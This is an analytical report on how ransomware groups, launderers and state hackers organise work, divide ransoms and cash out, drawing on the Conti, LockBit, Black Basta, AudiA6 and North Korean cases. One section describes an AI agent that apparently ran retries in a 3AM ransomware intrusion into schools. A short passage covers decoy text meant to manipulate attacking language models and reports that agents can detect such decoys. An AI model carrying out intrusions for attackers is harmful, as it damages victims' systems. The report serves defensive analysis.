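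Remote workers can also make a group appear to be in the wrong country. Suppose a group has two equally active operators, one in Moscow at UTC+3 and one in China at UTC+8, who both work steadily from 09:00 to 18:00 local time. Their combined activity runs from 01:00 to 15:00 UTC. A 09:00 to 18:00 working day contains 72% of that activity at UTC+3, at UTC+8 and at every whole-hour offset in between. An analyst might therefore conclude that the group was in Pakistan, at UTC+5, where neither operator works. Separating the activity by account or tool first may reveal the two people, unless they share accounts and tools.

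Ransomware affiliates have a good reason to encrypt files during the victim's night, when fewer people are around to stop them. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* similarly suggests that attacks exploiting software flaws may favor weekends, when they can spread through a network unnoticed. The times when an affiliate explored the network before encryption are probably a better guide to their normal hours. Some ransomware groups, such as Conti, did have a regular work schedule.

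Timestamps from one victim often aren't enough to tell whether an attacker was working daytime hours or waiting for the victim's night. According to China Daily, Chinese authorities found that the NSA often attacked a Chinese timekeeping center between late night and early morning in Beijing. Those hours largely match the working day on the American East Coast, so the timestamps would look much the same if a group from another country had been avoiding Chinese staff. Victims in other time zones can help separate the two explanations. In winter, an affiliate who waits until 02:00 in each victim's city would attack London at 02:00 UTC and Los Angeles at 10:00 UTC, while one who keeps a fixed schedule at home would attack both at about the same UTC hour.

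### Seconds between retries in the 3AM case

Shorter intervals can suggest how people and software divided the work within a single session. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes an intrusion investigated by the security company Bitdefender. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a British school, then set up connections between separate networks to reach other schools. Bitdefender concluded that a person did some of the work and that an AI agent probably did the rest.

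On September 13, the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, and ran a version with one small change 49 seconds after that. Another 47 seconds later, the attacker tried a complete rewrite with a different tool. Across nine retries, the gaps ranged from 40 to 101 seconds and did not depend on how much the attacker had changed. The attacker took minutes to issue a new task. Before the retries that day, the commands had been simpler and had come two to sixteen minutes apart.

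Each gap includes the time to run the command, read the result and write the next attempt. A person typing 200 characters a minute needs about six seconds to change 20 characters but three minutes to write 600 new ones, so a full rewrite typed by hand should produce a much longer gap than a small change. The unchanged repeat required no writing and took 41 seconds. If running and reading took about as long in the next two attempts, the small change took about eight seconds to write and the full rewrite about six, which a language model could easily do. Baciu interpreted the pattern as a person choosing the next step while a model handled the retries.

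The commands also contained signs that an AI model had written them. The attacker tried to reach the schools' backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake typical of writing from memory. Some scripts labeled their own output or existed in several numbered revisions, which Bitdefender also considered typical of a model.

If this reading is right, analysts should give little weight to the retries when they estimate the attacker's working hours. A model can retry at any time of day, but the start of each new task still reflects when a person was awake to choose it. For a similar reason, CVERC based its estimate of the attackers' hours on tools that require a human operator.

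Baciu called this an interpretation, not a finding. Investigators had no access to the attacker's computer, so they could not identify the model or tell whether it was running there or somewhere else. They also could not rule out that a person was copying commands and results between a chatbot and the victim's network, in which case the model would be writing the commands but a human would be issuing each one. An experienced affiliate with a file of prepared alternatives could also paste in a complete rewrite within seconds without using a model. The odd mistakes and numbered revisions make this less likely, though people produce those too. Nine retries are also a small sample, and a slow command could hide differences in writing time.

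Decoy systems can provide firmer evidence than timing. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoys, first proposed in late 2024, that contain text meant to manipulate an attacking language model into revealing itself. Investigators can then examine how the attacker responds to the text instead of judging whether someone could have typed a command in six seconds. But some agents can recognize decoys. One identified them correctly 97% of the time when its instructions explained what to look for, compared with 19% without that help. The schools' networks were real, so Bitdefender had only the attacker's behavior as evidence.

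## Launderers and the division of the proceeds

Encrypting a victim's files earns nothing until somebody collects the ransom, divides it and turns it into money the group can spend. A launderer needs accounts that banks or cryptocurrency exchanges will accept, identities to open them with, a supply of cash, and partners who will risk arrest by handling stolen money. People who are good at intrusions seldom have all of these, so they often pay somebody who does.

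Espionage units mostly don't need launderers, because the government pays their staff. North Korea is the main exception, since its hackers steal to fund the state.

### Money mules

*Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a 2019 review of research on criminal networks by Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, describes three layers. Core members plan the crimes, facilitators sell them services such as malware, and money mules at the bottom lend out their bank accounts for a fee. In a typical bank fraud, malware transfers money from the victim's account to a mule's, and the mule withdraws it as quickly as possible. The mule generally needs an account in the victim's country, because banks notice and stop unusual transfers abroad. Dutch criminals recruited mules mainly from 18- to 22-year-olds in poor areas of big cities.

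The supply of mules limits how much a group can steal. If each mule can withdraw w a day and the bank takes d days to react, a group that wants to withdraw S needs

S / (wd) mules.

If the group has €300,000 to withdraw, the daily limit is €1,000 per mule and the bank reacts after two days, the group needs 150 mules, any of whom could talk to the police or keep the money. With a limit of €5,000, it needs only 30. This is why some groups have recruited bank employees to raise the limits.

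Leukfeldt and colleagues consider spending the proceeds safely a major bottleneck in financial cybercrime. Online offenders liked cash as much as traditional criminals do, but exchanging digital money for cash often leaves a trace. Regular exchanges may ask for identification, so offenders went to private bitcoin traders, who charged a relatively high commission.

### A Conti ransom of 22 bitcoin

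A ransom paid in cryptocurrency reaches the criminals without passing through a mule's bank account. But bitcoin's public record, the blockchain, lists every transfer between addresses, though not who controls each address. Researchers who can connect a few addresses to a group can therefore see how it divides its income.

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traces payments to Conti using the group's internal messages, which leaked in 2022. In one example, 22 bitcoin arrived from Gemini, an American exchange, and was split into 25% and 75%. Gray and colleagues interpret the smaller part, 5.5 bitcoin, as Conti's share and the other 16.5 as the affiliate's. One bitcoin from the payment eventually reached an address in the leaked messages, where members mostly posted addresses to collect their pay and expenses. Other funds went to Garantex, an exchange under sanctions.

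The researchers started with 32 known Conti ransom addresses. At 17 of them, the money split immediately between two wallets by an exact percentage. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40%, and was 20% in nine cases. They then looked for other addresses that received money almost entirely from low-risk exchanges or from one large cluster of addresses with an unknown owner. The money also had to split by a multiple of 5%, and some of it had to end up at an address from the leak.

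This turned up 75 more likely ransom addresses, which had received $83.9 million. The payments already known brought the total to $104.4 million. About $26.5 million of the new payments probably belonged to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor. The true total must be higher, because almost half of the known Conti addresses showed no split and the search would have missed similar payments. The researchers also cite a commercial estimate that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone. The 75 new addresses aren't evidence that round percentages were normal, because the researchers selected addresses that had them.

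Data on many of the known payments came from Ransomwhere, a public database that is now out of date. Stoik Labs' *Following one ransom, properly* notes that it has no entries for Qilin, one of the busiest groups. Stoik Labs traced a Qilin ransom itself and found an 80/20 split.

Most of the ransom money in the Conti study came from two sources, the unknown cluster ($73.4 million) and Gemini (about $23 million). The cluster may belong to a firm that negotiates and pays ransoms for victims. The researchers traced $17.9 million onward to the exchange Huobi, $12.6 million to Binance, and $14.4 million to Ren, a service that moves funds between blockchains. Huobi and Binance check customers' identities, but criminal exchanges had opened accounts there and used them to trade for their own clients.

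Conti hid its money inconsistently. Some wallets in the leak sent funds to Gemini, a regulated exchange in the United States, which was trying to arrest the group's members. But the group did have access to a specialist. In 2023, the United States and Britain sanctioned seven members of the overlapping Trickbot group, including one known as "tropa", whom they listed for money laundering.

### LockBit takes its share first

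In May 2025 someone hacked the ransomware group LockBit and published its management database. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, searched the database's negotiation chats and found 19 bitcoin addresses that had received payments, presumably from victims, totaling 6.77 bitcoin. In 16 of these cases, 19% to 20% of the money went to an address in LockBit's records. The other 80% or so probably went to the affiliate.

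LockBit often took its share almost as soon as the victim paid. The rest could go unmoved for up to about a week, perhaps because the group was waiting to see whether anyone would send more. A group that collects the ransom itself doesn't have to trust its affiliates to hand over its share. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen that ran a separate leak site while extorting two dozen victims, and cheated the group of its cut.

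The 16 shares total only 0.67 bitcoin. Three other addresses in LockBit's records received about 4.3 bitcoin from senders that Castaño and colleagues could not match to a chat. If those payments were also 20% shares, they came from ransoms totaling more than 21 bitcoin, over three times the total in the chats. The study is therefore good evidence of how LockBit divided a ransom, but not of how much it earned.

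Exchanges were again the usual destination. About 26% of the money went to three of them immediately. In seven cases, what was probably the affiliate's share later ended up at one of two exchange addresses that had each received more than 200,000 bitcoin, nearly all of which must have come from other customers. Once an exchange pools its customers' money, the blockchain no longer shows who withdraws it, so investigators need the exchange's own records.

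### Aurora's changing shares

A fixed 80/20 split is not universal. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K*, published in August 2026, describes an exposed folder belonging to a Russian-speaking affiliate of the ransomware group Aurora. The affiliate had targeted more than twenty organizations since April. CloudSEK used a key in the ransomware to read a finished negotiation, and the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs helped trace the payment. The wallet held 7 bitcoin, which looked more like the proceeds of several ransoms than of one.

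The two companies found two confirmed payments and two likely ones that moved through the same laundering network. The payments split 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. Human sources had separately told CloudSEK that Aurora negotiates the affiliate's cut for each victim, based partly on the size of the ransom.

After further transfers, money from both sides of a split sometimes ended up in the same cluster of addresses. CloudSEK suggested that the affiliate and the group might be deliberately pooling their money, or that the original split might not be a simple division between them. A launderer who worked for both would produce the same pattern. If the split involved other people, the four ratios would not measure the affiliate's cut and would no longer support what the sources said. Four payments are also too few to show how Aurora usually pays.

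### What the launderer keeps

None of these traces shows the launderer's fee, but a police case does. Customers of a service called AudiA6 sent it stolen cryptocurrency and got "cleaned" funds back within about an hour, minus a commission of 3% to 10%, according to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026). Police shut the service down in June 2026 and suspect it of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025.

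Suppose that Conti and its affiliate had both sent their whole shares of the 22-bitcoin ransom through a service with these prices. They would have ended up with:

| Recipient | Bitcoin, at 3% commission | Bitcoin, at 10% commission |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| Conti | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Launderer | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The launderer takes a small share from each of many customers. A commission of 3% to 10% on €336 million is about €10 million to €34 million. Police seized more than 80 vehicles and several properties but froze or seized less than €0.8 million in cryptocurrency. The service returned customers' money within an hour, so it held little of it at any time.

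The launderer's commission has to cover the cost of identities as well as software. FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), a republished Europol announcement, reports that investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to mule accounts at exchanges. AudiA6 opened accounts with stolen or purchased identities, and many were connected to Russian-speaking intermediaries it had recruited for this purpose. If the €336 million had passed evenly through 6,000 accounts, each would have handled about €56,000 over four years.

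Rival ransomware groups used the same launderer, AudiA6. TRM Labs' *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6* (2026) identifies 20 groups that sent it money, led by BlackCat ($9.1 million), Qilin ($7.1 million) and LockBit ($4.4 million). TRM Labs could link only $79 million of AudiA6's traffic to crime, including $63 million to ransomware. The $79 million is far below the police figure, but tracing can count only money already known to come from crime.

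### North Korea after the Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. Five days after the theft, the FBI said the hackers had converted some of the money to bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. In April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and just under 4% was frozen.

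Hackers can do the early transfers themselves, but they need other people to get cash. In October 2025, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which eleven countries track violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, described a nine-step laundering process that involved brokers who trade directly with customers, according to *New Report Reveals the Alarming Reach of North Korea's Crypto Hackers* (Kim, 2025). Brokers in China, Russia and Cambodia helped turn stolen funds into ordinary currency. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024* adds that Chinese intermediaries had a central role.

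North Korea can also spend some stolen cryptocurrency without cashing it out first. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that the country uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons. A supplier who accepts stolen bitcoin has to cash it out instead, and presumably charges for this. North Korea also uses its own IT workers abroad to launder money.

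Some of the outside help comes from laundering businesses with many other customers. Particle.news' *11-Nation Report*, a summary of the monitoring team's findings, lists Huione Pay among the laundering routes. Huione Pay is part of a Cambodian group that the U.S. Treasury has sanctioned. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2023 to $46.1 billion, and much of the increase came from businesses like the vendors who sold laundering services through Huione. That total includes many kinds of crime and counts money moved, so it doesn't measure laundering alone or the vendors' earnings. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialized networks that sell laundering as a service to other criminals.

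The monitoring team attributed about $2.84 billion in thefts since the start of 2024 to North Korea. Protos' *CHART* (2025) reports that the security researcher Taylor Monahan disputed several of the attributions, including the SwissBorg and UwU Lend thefts. She did not dispute the Bybit theft, which makes up about half the total. In January 2026 the U.S. State Department put North Korea's thefts in 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea ramps up cybertheft following $2.3 bil. crypto haul* (2025) cites a 2025 total of $2.02 billion, 51% more than in 2024, from fewer but larger attacks.

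### Twenty minutes to steal $6 billion

A theft in October 2026 was more than four times as large as the Bybit theft. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, about $6.36 billion left wallets belonging to the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which belongs to North Korea's military intelligence service. The theft raised TRM Labs' total for North Korea in 2026 to $7.4 billion, or 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide that year.

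Other companies froze nearly $2.7 billion, or about 42%, compared with less than 4% after Bybit. Much of the frozen money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. A stablecoin's issuer can often block particular addresses. Nobody can do this with bitcoin or ether, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in such assets. Even after the largest freezes, they had more left to launder than they had taken from Bybit.

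Laundering went much more slowly than the theft. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers* (2026) reports that by November 2, the thieves had begun converting about 970,000 Solana tokens to bitcoin. The tokens were worth about $97 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, or 1.5% of the amount stolen. The thieves made more than 3,000 transfers among over 1,000 wallets, and some of the money returned to wallets it had already passed through. Blockchain analysts took this as a sign that software was choosing the routes. More than $1 billion in ether and $1.42 billion in bitcoin had barely moved.

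Software can create almost unlimited wallets, but laundering would still be limited by the number of brokers with cash, which software can't increase. If brokers could absorb $10 million a day, for example, they would need 240 days to absorb $2.4 billion. At AudiA6's prices, they would earn between $72 million and $240 million. North Korea may get a volume discount, or it may pay extra because so many investigators are watching the money.

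The thieves may also be waiting. A state that doesn't need the money soon can leave bitcoin untouched for years, so slow movement alone doesn't prove that it lacks launderers. But waiting gives investigators more time to identify the wallets, and the price of bitcoin may fall.

### Where the bottleneck is now

Cryptocurrency removed the bottleneck in receiving criminal proceeds. A ransomware group can collect $10 million from abroad as easily as $10,000, and no bank can reverse the payment. The group therefore doesn't need 150 young people with local bank accounts to withdraw the money.

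Criminals now use mules at the other end of the process, where they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. AudiA6's 6,000 identity records served much the same purpose as the bank accounts that Leukfeldt and colleagues described, since exchanges also check who their customers are. AudiA6 could still charge a commission of up to 10%, which suggests that cashing out has not become easy. If it had, competition should have pushed the commission down toward what honest customers pay an exchange.

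Ransomware groups also rely on few places to cash out. TRM Labs found that between 600 and 760 services receive ransom money in any given year, but the top five take 42% to 57% of it. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems, because honest customers also prefer large exchanges, where they can sell a lot of bitcoin without moving the price. The effect of police action is more informative, because it indicates that individual launderers are replaceable but that criminals soon depend on a few again. The top five's share fell to 42% in 2023, after police disrupted several important services, then recovered to 51% in 2025.

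The methods used before cash-out have changed more. In 2021, ransomware groups sent $152 million through mixers, which pool many customers' funds to hide their origin. In 2024 they sent only $48 million this way. By 2025 they were sending $100 million through bridges, which transfer value from one blockchain to another. Bridges have many legitimate users, so police can't shut them down as readily as mixers built for criminals. Bridges make money harder to follow, but someone still has to exchange it for cash.

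Laundering probably costs criminals more than the commission. Castaño and colleagues found LockBit affiliates who offered victims a discount of around 20% for paying in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than bitcoin. The discount is twice AudiA6's highest commission, so the affiliates may have been willing to give up a good deal of money to reduce their risk of arrest as well as their laundering fees. The discount may also have been a bargaining tactic, since an affiliate who expects to haggle can start with a higher demand.

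## Managers, payroll and partnerships

Developers, brokers and launderers can sell their work to strangers, but somebody has to find them, agree on terms, pay them and deal with those who cheat. A group can hire the specialists as staff or share the proceeds with them as partners, and a state can also pay a contractor. The choice affects the coordination cost C(n) and determines who loses money when an intrusion fails.

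### Conti as an employer

The ransomware group Conti ran much of its business with salaried staff. The archive of its internal chats that appeared in February 2022 includes 168,624 messages from its main chat server, sent under 463 aliases over about 20 months.

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) sorts Conti's staff into departments. Coders wrote the malware and its control panels, testers ran the malware against security products, and "crypters" altered it so those products wouldn't detect it. System administrators maintained servers, and reverse engineers took other people's software apart to see how it worked. An offensive team worked inside victims' networks. Other staff researched victims' finances and negotiated with them, and a human resources department did the hiring. According to Krebs on Security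 (2022), departments had their own budgets, schedules and senior managers. Conti seems to have contracted out most of its spam.

Gray and colleagues quote a monthly salary budget that a manager called Mango sent to Stern, the group's leader:

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
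| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Mango counted 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 on July 30. *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, a study by Sancho and Fuentes for Trend Micro, put Conti's total at around 350, of whom about 60 were paid from one bitcoin fund. The counts probably differ mostly because they include different groups of people, although the payroll also rose and fell sharply. On several occasions, Conti fired many people at once as a precaution after security breaches.

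Most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, paid in bitcoin on the 1st and 15th. When the group advertised jobs at $2,000, forum users said it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango replied that some coders made $5,000 to $10,000. Negotiators and the people who researched victims worked on commission, for 0.5% to 1% of the ransom. A $1 million ransom would earn a negotiator $5,000 to $10,000, or between two and a half and ten months of ordinary pay.

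A salary protects the worker if victims refuse to pay, but it also gives the worker less reason to work hard. Conti's managers tried to offset this with reports, reviews and fines. They fined one employee $100 for missing a payment. The fines funded an employee-of-the-month award worth half the winner's salary. When fines didn't motivate people enough, managers threatened to dismiss them.

Hiring took a lot of work. HR staff searched Russian job sites, using software that gave them unauthorized access to one site's résumé database, and complained that most candidates were unsuitable. They removed the candidate's name from each résumé before passing it on, then relayed questions between the candidate and the technical manager so that neither learned who the other was. HR often couldn't set the salary, so senior management had to make the offer. Stern also offered coders a bonus for recruiting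 acquaintances, equal to the new hire's second salary payment. The bonus was due only if the hire stayed more than a month, which suggests that many didn't.

Some recruits did not know whom they were working for. A manager told the programmer who probably wrote the back end of Trickbot, malware that Conti used to get into networks, that the software was for analyzing advertisements. Stern explained in another conversation that a coder might work on a single module without understanding the whole project. Once coders realized what they were building, Conti offered them a raise, and most apparently stayed. Dividing the work this finely let Conti recruit from the ordinary labor market, but coders had to rely on managers to explain how their modules should fit with the rest.

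Turnover was high among low-level staff, who complained of monotonous work and days without a break. If a group of 87 keeps people for six months on average, it has to hire about 15 a month to stay the same size. Employees worked five-day weeks, staggered so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer victims. One tester was told to work eight hours, finishing at 8 or 9 p.m. Moscow time, and to repeat the tests about every four hours because Microsoft updated its security software that often. The offensive team worked less predictable hours and had to be available even over New Year.

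The managers complained mostly about coordination. Several times a week, someone who managed servers or domains asked for money to pay an overdue bill. In March 2021 the fund for these bills was $1,240 short. In September 2020 an employee reported that Conti had forgotten to renew a domain and had probably lost control of infected computers because of it. Conti could easily afford such bills, but the people who knew they were due could not pay them. Mango also complained that staff sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day, which made affiliates nervous.

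Much of this depended on Stern, who paid many of the staff directly. Stern stopped replying in mid-January 2022, and employees began reporting salary problems. A few days before the chats became public, a manager told staff to take two or three months off, partly because the bosses were absent.

### How researchers assigned the roles

Gray and colleagues read all 168,624 messages and tried to work out what each alias did. A few people accounted for much of the traffic, so they ranked the aliases by degree centrality, which measures how connected each alias is to the others, and concentrated on the top 50. They recorded each one's role, boss, working relationships, tasks and any other aliases, and inferred from context what the chats did not state.

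The five most central aliases belonged to managers. Gray and colleagues concluded that the most important people in Conti were those who supervised the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. Their method favors this conclusion, because a manager who sends reminders to everyone will rank high, while a programmer who spends all day on one module may barely appear. The researchers found the less connected aliases much harder to identify. They tested how well three readers agreed on labels for bitcoin addresses, and got a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but this test did not cover the roles.

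Sources disagree about what the prominent alias "Buza" refers to. Krebs on Security took it as a name for Emotet, a malware operation that worked with Conti and had more than 50 coders of its own. Gray et al. and Check Point Research both describe Buza as a manager of Conti's coders. Conti's headcount could change by dozens of programmers depending on which reading is used.

The chats are also incomplete. Gray and colleagues concentrated on one server, but the teams that broke into networks used another, which held 88,110 messages. Some members encrypted their messages or sent reports through services that outsiders can't read. Conti handled ransom negotiations mainly through a separate control panel, and nobody recorded conversations in its offices.

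Sancho and Fuentes give a payroll of about $165,000 a month, which would come to $3.3 million over the 20 months of chats. Gray and colleagues found that addresses labeled as salary addresses had received $21.9 million. The difference could mean that the known payroll covers only a small part of the organization, or that the addresses also received profit shares and other income. Both are likely to some extent, since one manager's addresses alone took in $1.2 million.

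### Which jobs appear as a group grows

Sancho and Fuentes divide criminal businesses into three sizes:

| Size | Staff and affiliates | Annual revenue | Layers of management | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1–5 | Under $500,000 | 1 | Scan4You |
| Midsize | 6–49 | Up to $50 million | 2 | MaxiDed |
| Large | 50 or more | $50 million or more | 3 | Conti |

A small group usually has a leader, a coder, a network administrator and someone who helps customers. They handle the advertising, recruiting and money themselves. Scan4You, which let criminals check whether security products would detect their malware, had only two partners. One, who had a day job as a software developer, ran the servers and the website, while the other answered customers. At least five resellers brought in more business, some of them in Spanish- or German-speaking markets.

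In a midsize group, people can work full-time at one job, and somebody has to keep track of them. Prosecutors charged ten members of the bank-fraud group GozNym, including a leader, the leader's main assistant, a developer, a cashier and a specialist in taking over accounts. MaxiDed, which rented servers to criminals, had at least five administrators, who spent much of their time handling orders and complaints. Large groups add recruiters, accountants, middle managers and sometimes offices. Conti had an HR manager and six HR specialists, and rented two offices for $26,000 a month.

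Sancho and Fuentes chose the boundaries between classes themselves and illustrate each class mainly with one group, so the table is only a rough guide. Their income statements are mock-ups based partly on assumed wages. They also argue that criminal groups lack the social ties that hold ordinary companies together because their members work remotely. This describes Scan4You better than Conti, some of whose members worked in offices and drank wine with each other's families.

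A group does not need a large staff to attack many victims. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that appeared in mid-2025, listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, the second most of any ransomware group. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) found only nine accounts in the group's leaked chats. The administrator wrote the ransomware, ran the servers, assigned targets to teams of two or three, managed negotiations and payouts, and personally attacked at least one victim. The researchers had only a small part of the leaked data, so there were probably more members. Still, the group seems to have had nothing like Conti's HR department, because its affiliates were partners who worked for a share of the ransom.

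### LockBit and its affiliates

A ransomware group's affiliates usually break in and negotiate with victims, and they bear most of the risk. If a victim refuses to pay, the affiliate has worked for nothing and may also have paid a broker for access. The group loses much less, because it can reuse its software on the next victim.

The group can also spread its risk over many attacks. If each attack independently has a 20% chance of producing a ransom, an affiliate who carries out five a year has a 33% chance of earning nothing. A group whose affiliates carry out 60 a year can expect about 12 payments and has about a one in 650,000 chance of earning nothing. Affiliates therefore need savings or another income, which may be one reason Conti paid its testers and coders a salary.

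The group spends very little to add an affiliate. LockBit's leaked management database covers December 2024 to April 2025 and contains 75 user accounts. According to Castaño and colleagues, LockBit had labeled 62 of them "newbie", five "verified", four "pentester" (someone who tests networks by breaking into them) and one "scammer". Newcomers could join a low-tier program for $777. Only 12 of the bitcoin addresses set up for this fee had received money, or roughly $9,300 if each represents one fee. Others may have paid in Monero. The fee was probably meant more to discourage time-wasters than to make money. LockBit could admit dozens of beginners and see who brought in a ransom, without having to judge them beforehand as Conti's recruiters did.

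The drawback is that LockBit had little control over its affiliates. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) notes that affiliates can move between groups depending on commission, software and availability. One victim of the rival group RansomHub was confused to find itself negotiating with LockBit, because the affiliate had changed groups and taken the victim's data along. RansomHub may have lost its share of any ransom, though the chats don't show whether it had agreed to the move.

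Affiliates can also create risks that fall mainly on the group. LockBit avoided Russian victims, but its affiliates attacked at least one organization in Russia and another victim who spoke Russian. In both cases the administrator offered free decryption and blamed an infiltrator. The victims said the decryption software didn't work.

The group can cheat too, by keeping a ransom that it should have shared. Let s be the group's share, R the ransom it could steal, and F the total future ransoms it would lose if the affiliate, and anyone who heard about the theft, stopped working with it. Stealing gains the group an extra (1 − s)R but costs it sF, so honesty pays only if

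F > R(1 − s)/s.

A group that keeps a 20% share earns more by staying honest only if it expects future ransoms to total more than four times the one it could steal. With the 10% share that The Gentlemen advertise, the total has to be more than nine times as much. Offering affiliates a larger share therefore makes cheating more tempting for the group, unless it has many affiliates who would hear about the theft and leave.

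Affiliates who work together also need to agree on how to divide their share, including whether finding the way into a network earns as much as encrypting it. Members of The Gentlemen often split the affiliate's 90% among several people. One victim paid the group $190,000. At the advertised rate, $171,000 would go to the affiliates, or $57,000 each if three shared it equally.

### Black Basta between the two forms

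Black Basta, which former Conti members started in 2022, combined a payroll with profit shares. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) found 49 accounts in the group's leaked chats, which run from September 2023 to September 2024. Of these, 21 were active for at least 250 days. The rest included temporary staff and outside collaborators, some of whom stayed only a few days. Some members lived and worked together in an office, where the leader could supervise them in person.

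Black Basta's form of pay depended on the job. Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) reports that callers who pressured victims by phone earned about $5 per answered call, or $20 to $50 on a good day. One negotiator probably received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. A senior developer who managed the group's servers seems to have received only a share of ransoms, about 10% of one and 15% of another. The leader, known as gg, took roughly 20% when an outside partner had broken in. If members did the whole job themselves, gg collected the ransom and distributed part of it, in one case about $2.4 million of nearly $6 million.

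This arrangement matches pay to what the leader can check. Anyone can count answered calls, but a developer's work is hard to judge from outside, so a share of the proceeds gives the developer a reason to work well. Members also depend on gg to calculate their shares honestly.

Decisions by the leader, gg, could put other people's income at risk. The negotiator once studied a victim's accounts and concluded that it could pay at most $400,000, but gg wanted $500,000. If the group could be sure of $400,000 but risked getting nothing by asking for more, the higher demand made sense only if the victim was at least 80% likely to accept it. In May 2024 the negotiator warned that an attack gg had approved on a hospital network could end in deaths, no payment and a crackdown on the group.

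The salary and office did not secure people's loyalty. The same negotiator was also working for BlackSuit, another ransomware group. heise online's *Insights into the ransomware business* reports disputes over unequal pay and over attacks on Russian banks, which could provoke the authorities at home. According to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*, some operators took ransoms without supplying working decryption software, and key members left for Cactus and other groups. An operator who cheats a victim still gets the ransom, but later victims may then refuse to pay anyone who uses the group's name.

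Coordination was heavily centralized. In Yoshikawa and colleagues' per-account counts, the leader, gg, sent 83,450 of about 196,000 messages, or 42%. Police detained gg in June 2024, and the group's message traffic declined from July. Yoshikawa and colleagues thought summer holidays, fear of the police and a move to another chat platform could all have contributed, so the decline is only weak evidence that the group couldn't function without its leader.

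### Trust between anonymous partners

The inequality above assumes that people find out when a group cheats, and Lusthaus describes how they do. A criminal who knows a partner only by an online name can't threaten them in person if a deal goes wrong, so the partner's record matters more than anything else. His interviewees preferred people they had worked with before. When they needed someone new, they asked acquaintances for a recommendation or looked up what others had written about a candidate.

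Published reviews let members cooperate with thousands of people instead of a handful, and spare them from investigating every partner alone. Lusthaus compares the people who provide escrow and arbitration to mafias, which guarantee deals in other illegal markets.

Working with old colleagues is easier still, as Black Basta's founders could do after leaving Conti. But a track record under one alias only discourages cheating while its owner wants to keep that alias. An affiliate who plans to retire, or can start again under another name, has less to lose. The interviews are good evidence that these safeguards exist and that criminals value them. They don't show how often partners cheat, and neither does LockBit's single "scammer" label, because a group would only label the people it had caught.

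### i-SOON and its government customers

The Chinese contractor i-SOON did not need to hide from its own government, so it could operate openly as a company. It had tens of millions of dollars in revenue and, at times, more than 100 employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which announced charges against ten Chinese nationals in March 2025. The indictment alleges that i-SOON worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. These bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another, so i-SOON had to win them over separately.

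The company charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked, and more if the customer wanted the contents analyzed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. At those prices, it would have to break into 133 to 1,000 inboxes to earn $10 million. It also sold tools, and the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, counted 22 products in price lists from the company's leaked files, most of them in a category called "Public Safety". Prices depended on how long a product was expected to last and how many the customer ordered, and some products were sold in bundles.

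Contractors who are paid per successful intrusion bear the risk of failure. If an attempt costs $5,000 in labor and one in four succeeds, each inbox costs $20,000 to obtain, twice the lowest price. Salaried GRU or FSB officers get paid whether or not an intrusion succeeds, so their government bears that risk.

Selling to the state also required staff. i-SOON opened a subsidiary in Yunnan in 2017 and a similar one in Jiangsu in 2020. HarfangLab, a French security company, found that the Yunnan office had mostly sales and technical support staff. i-SOON also held a secrecy clearance and was a certified supplier to the Ministry of Public Security. These credentials gave customers some of the assurance that a seller's reputation provides on a criminal forum, but they didn't guarantee that customers would be satisfied or pay on time.

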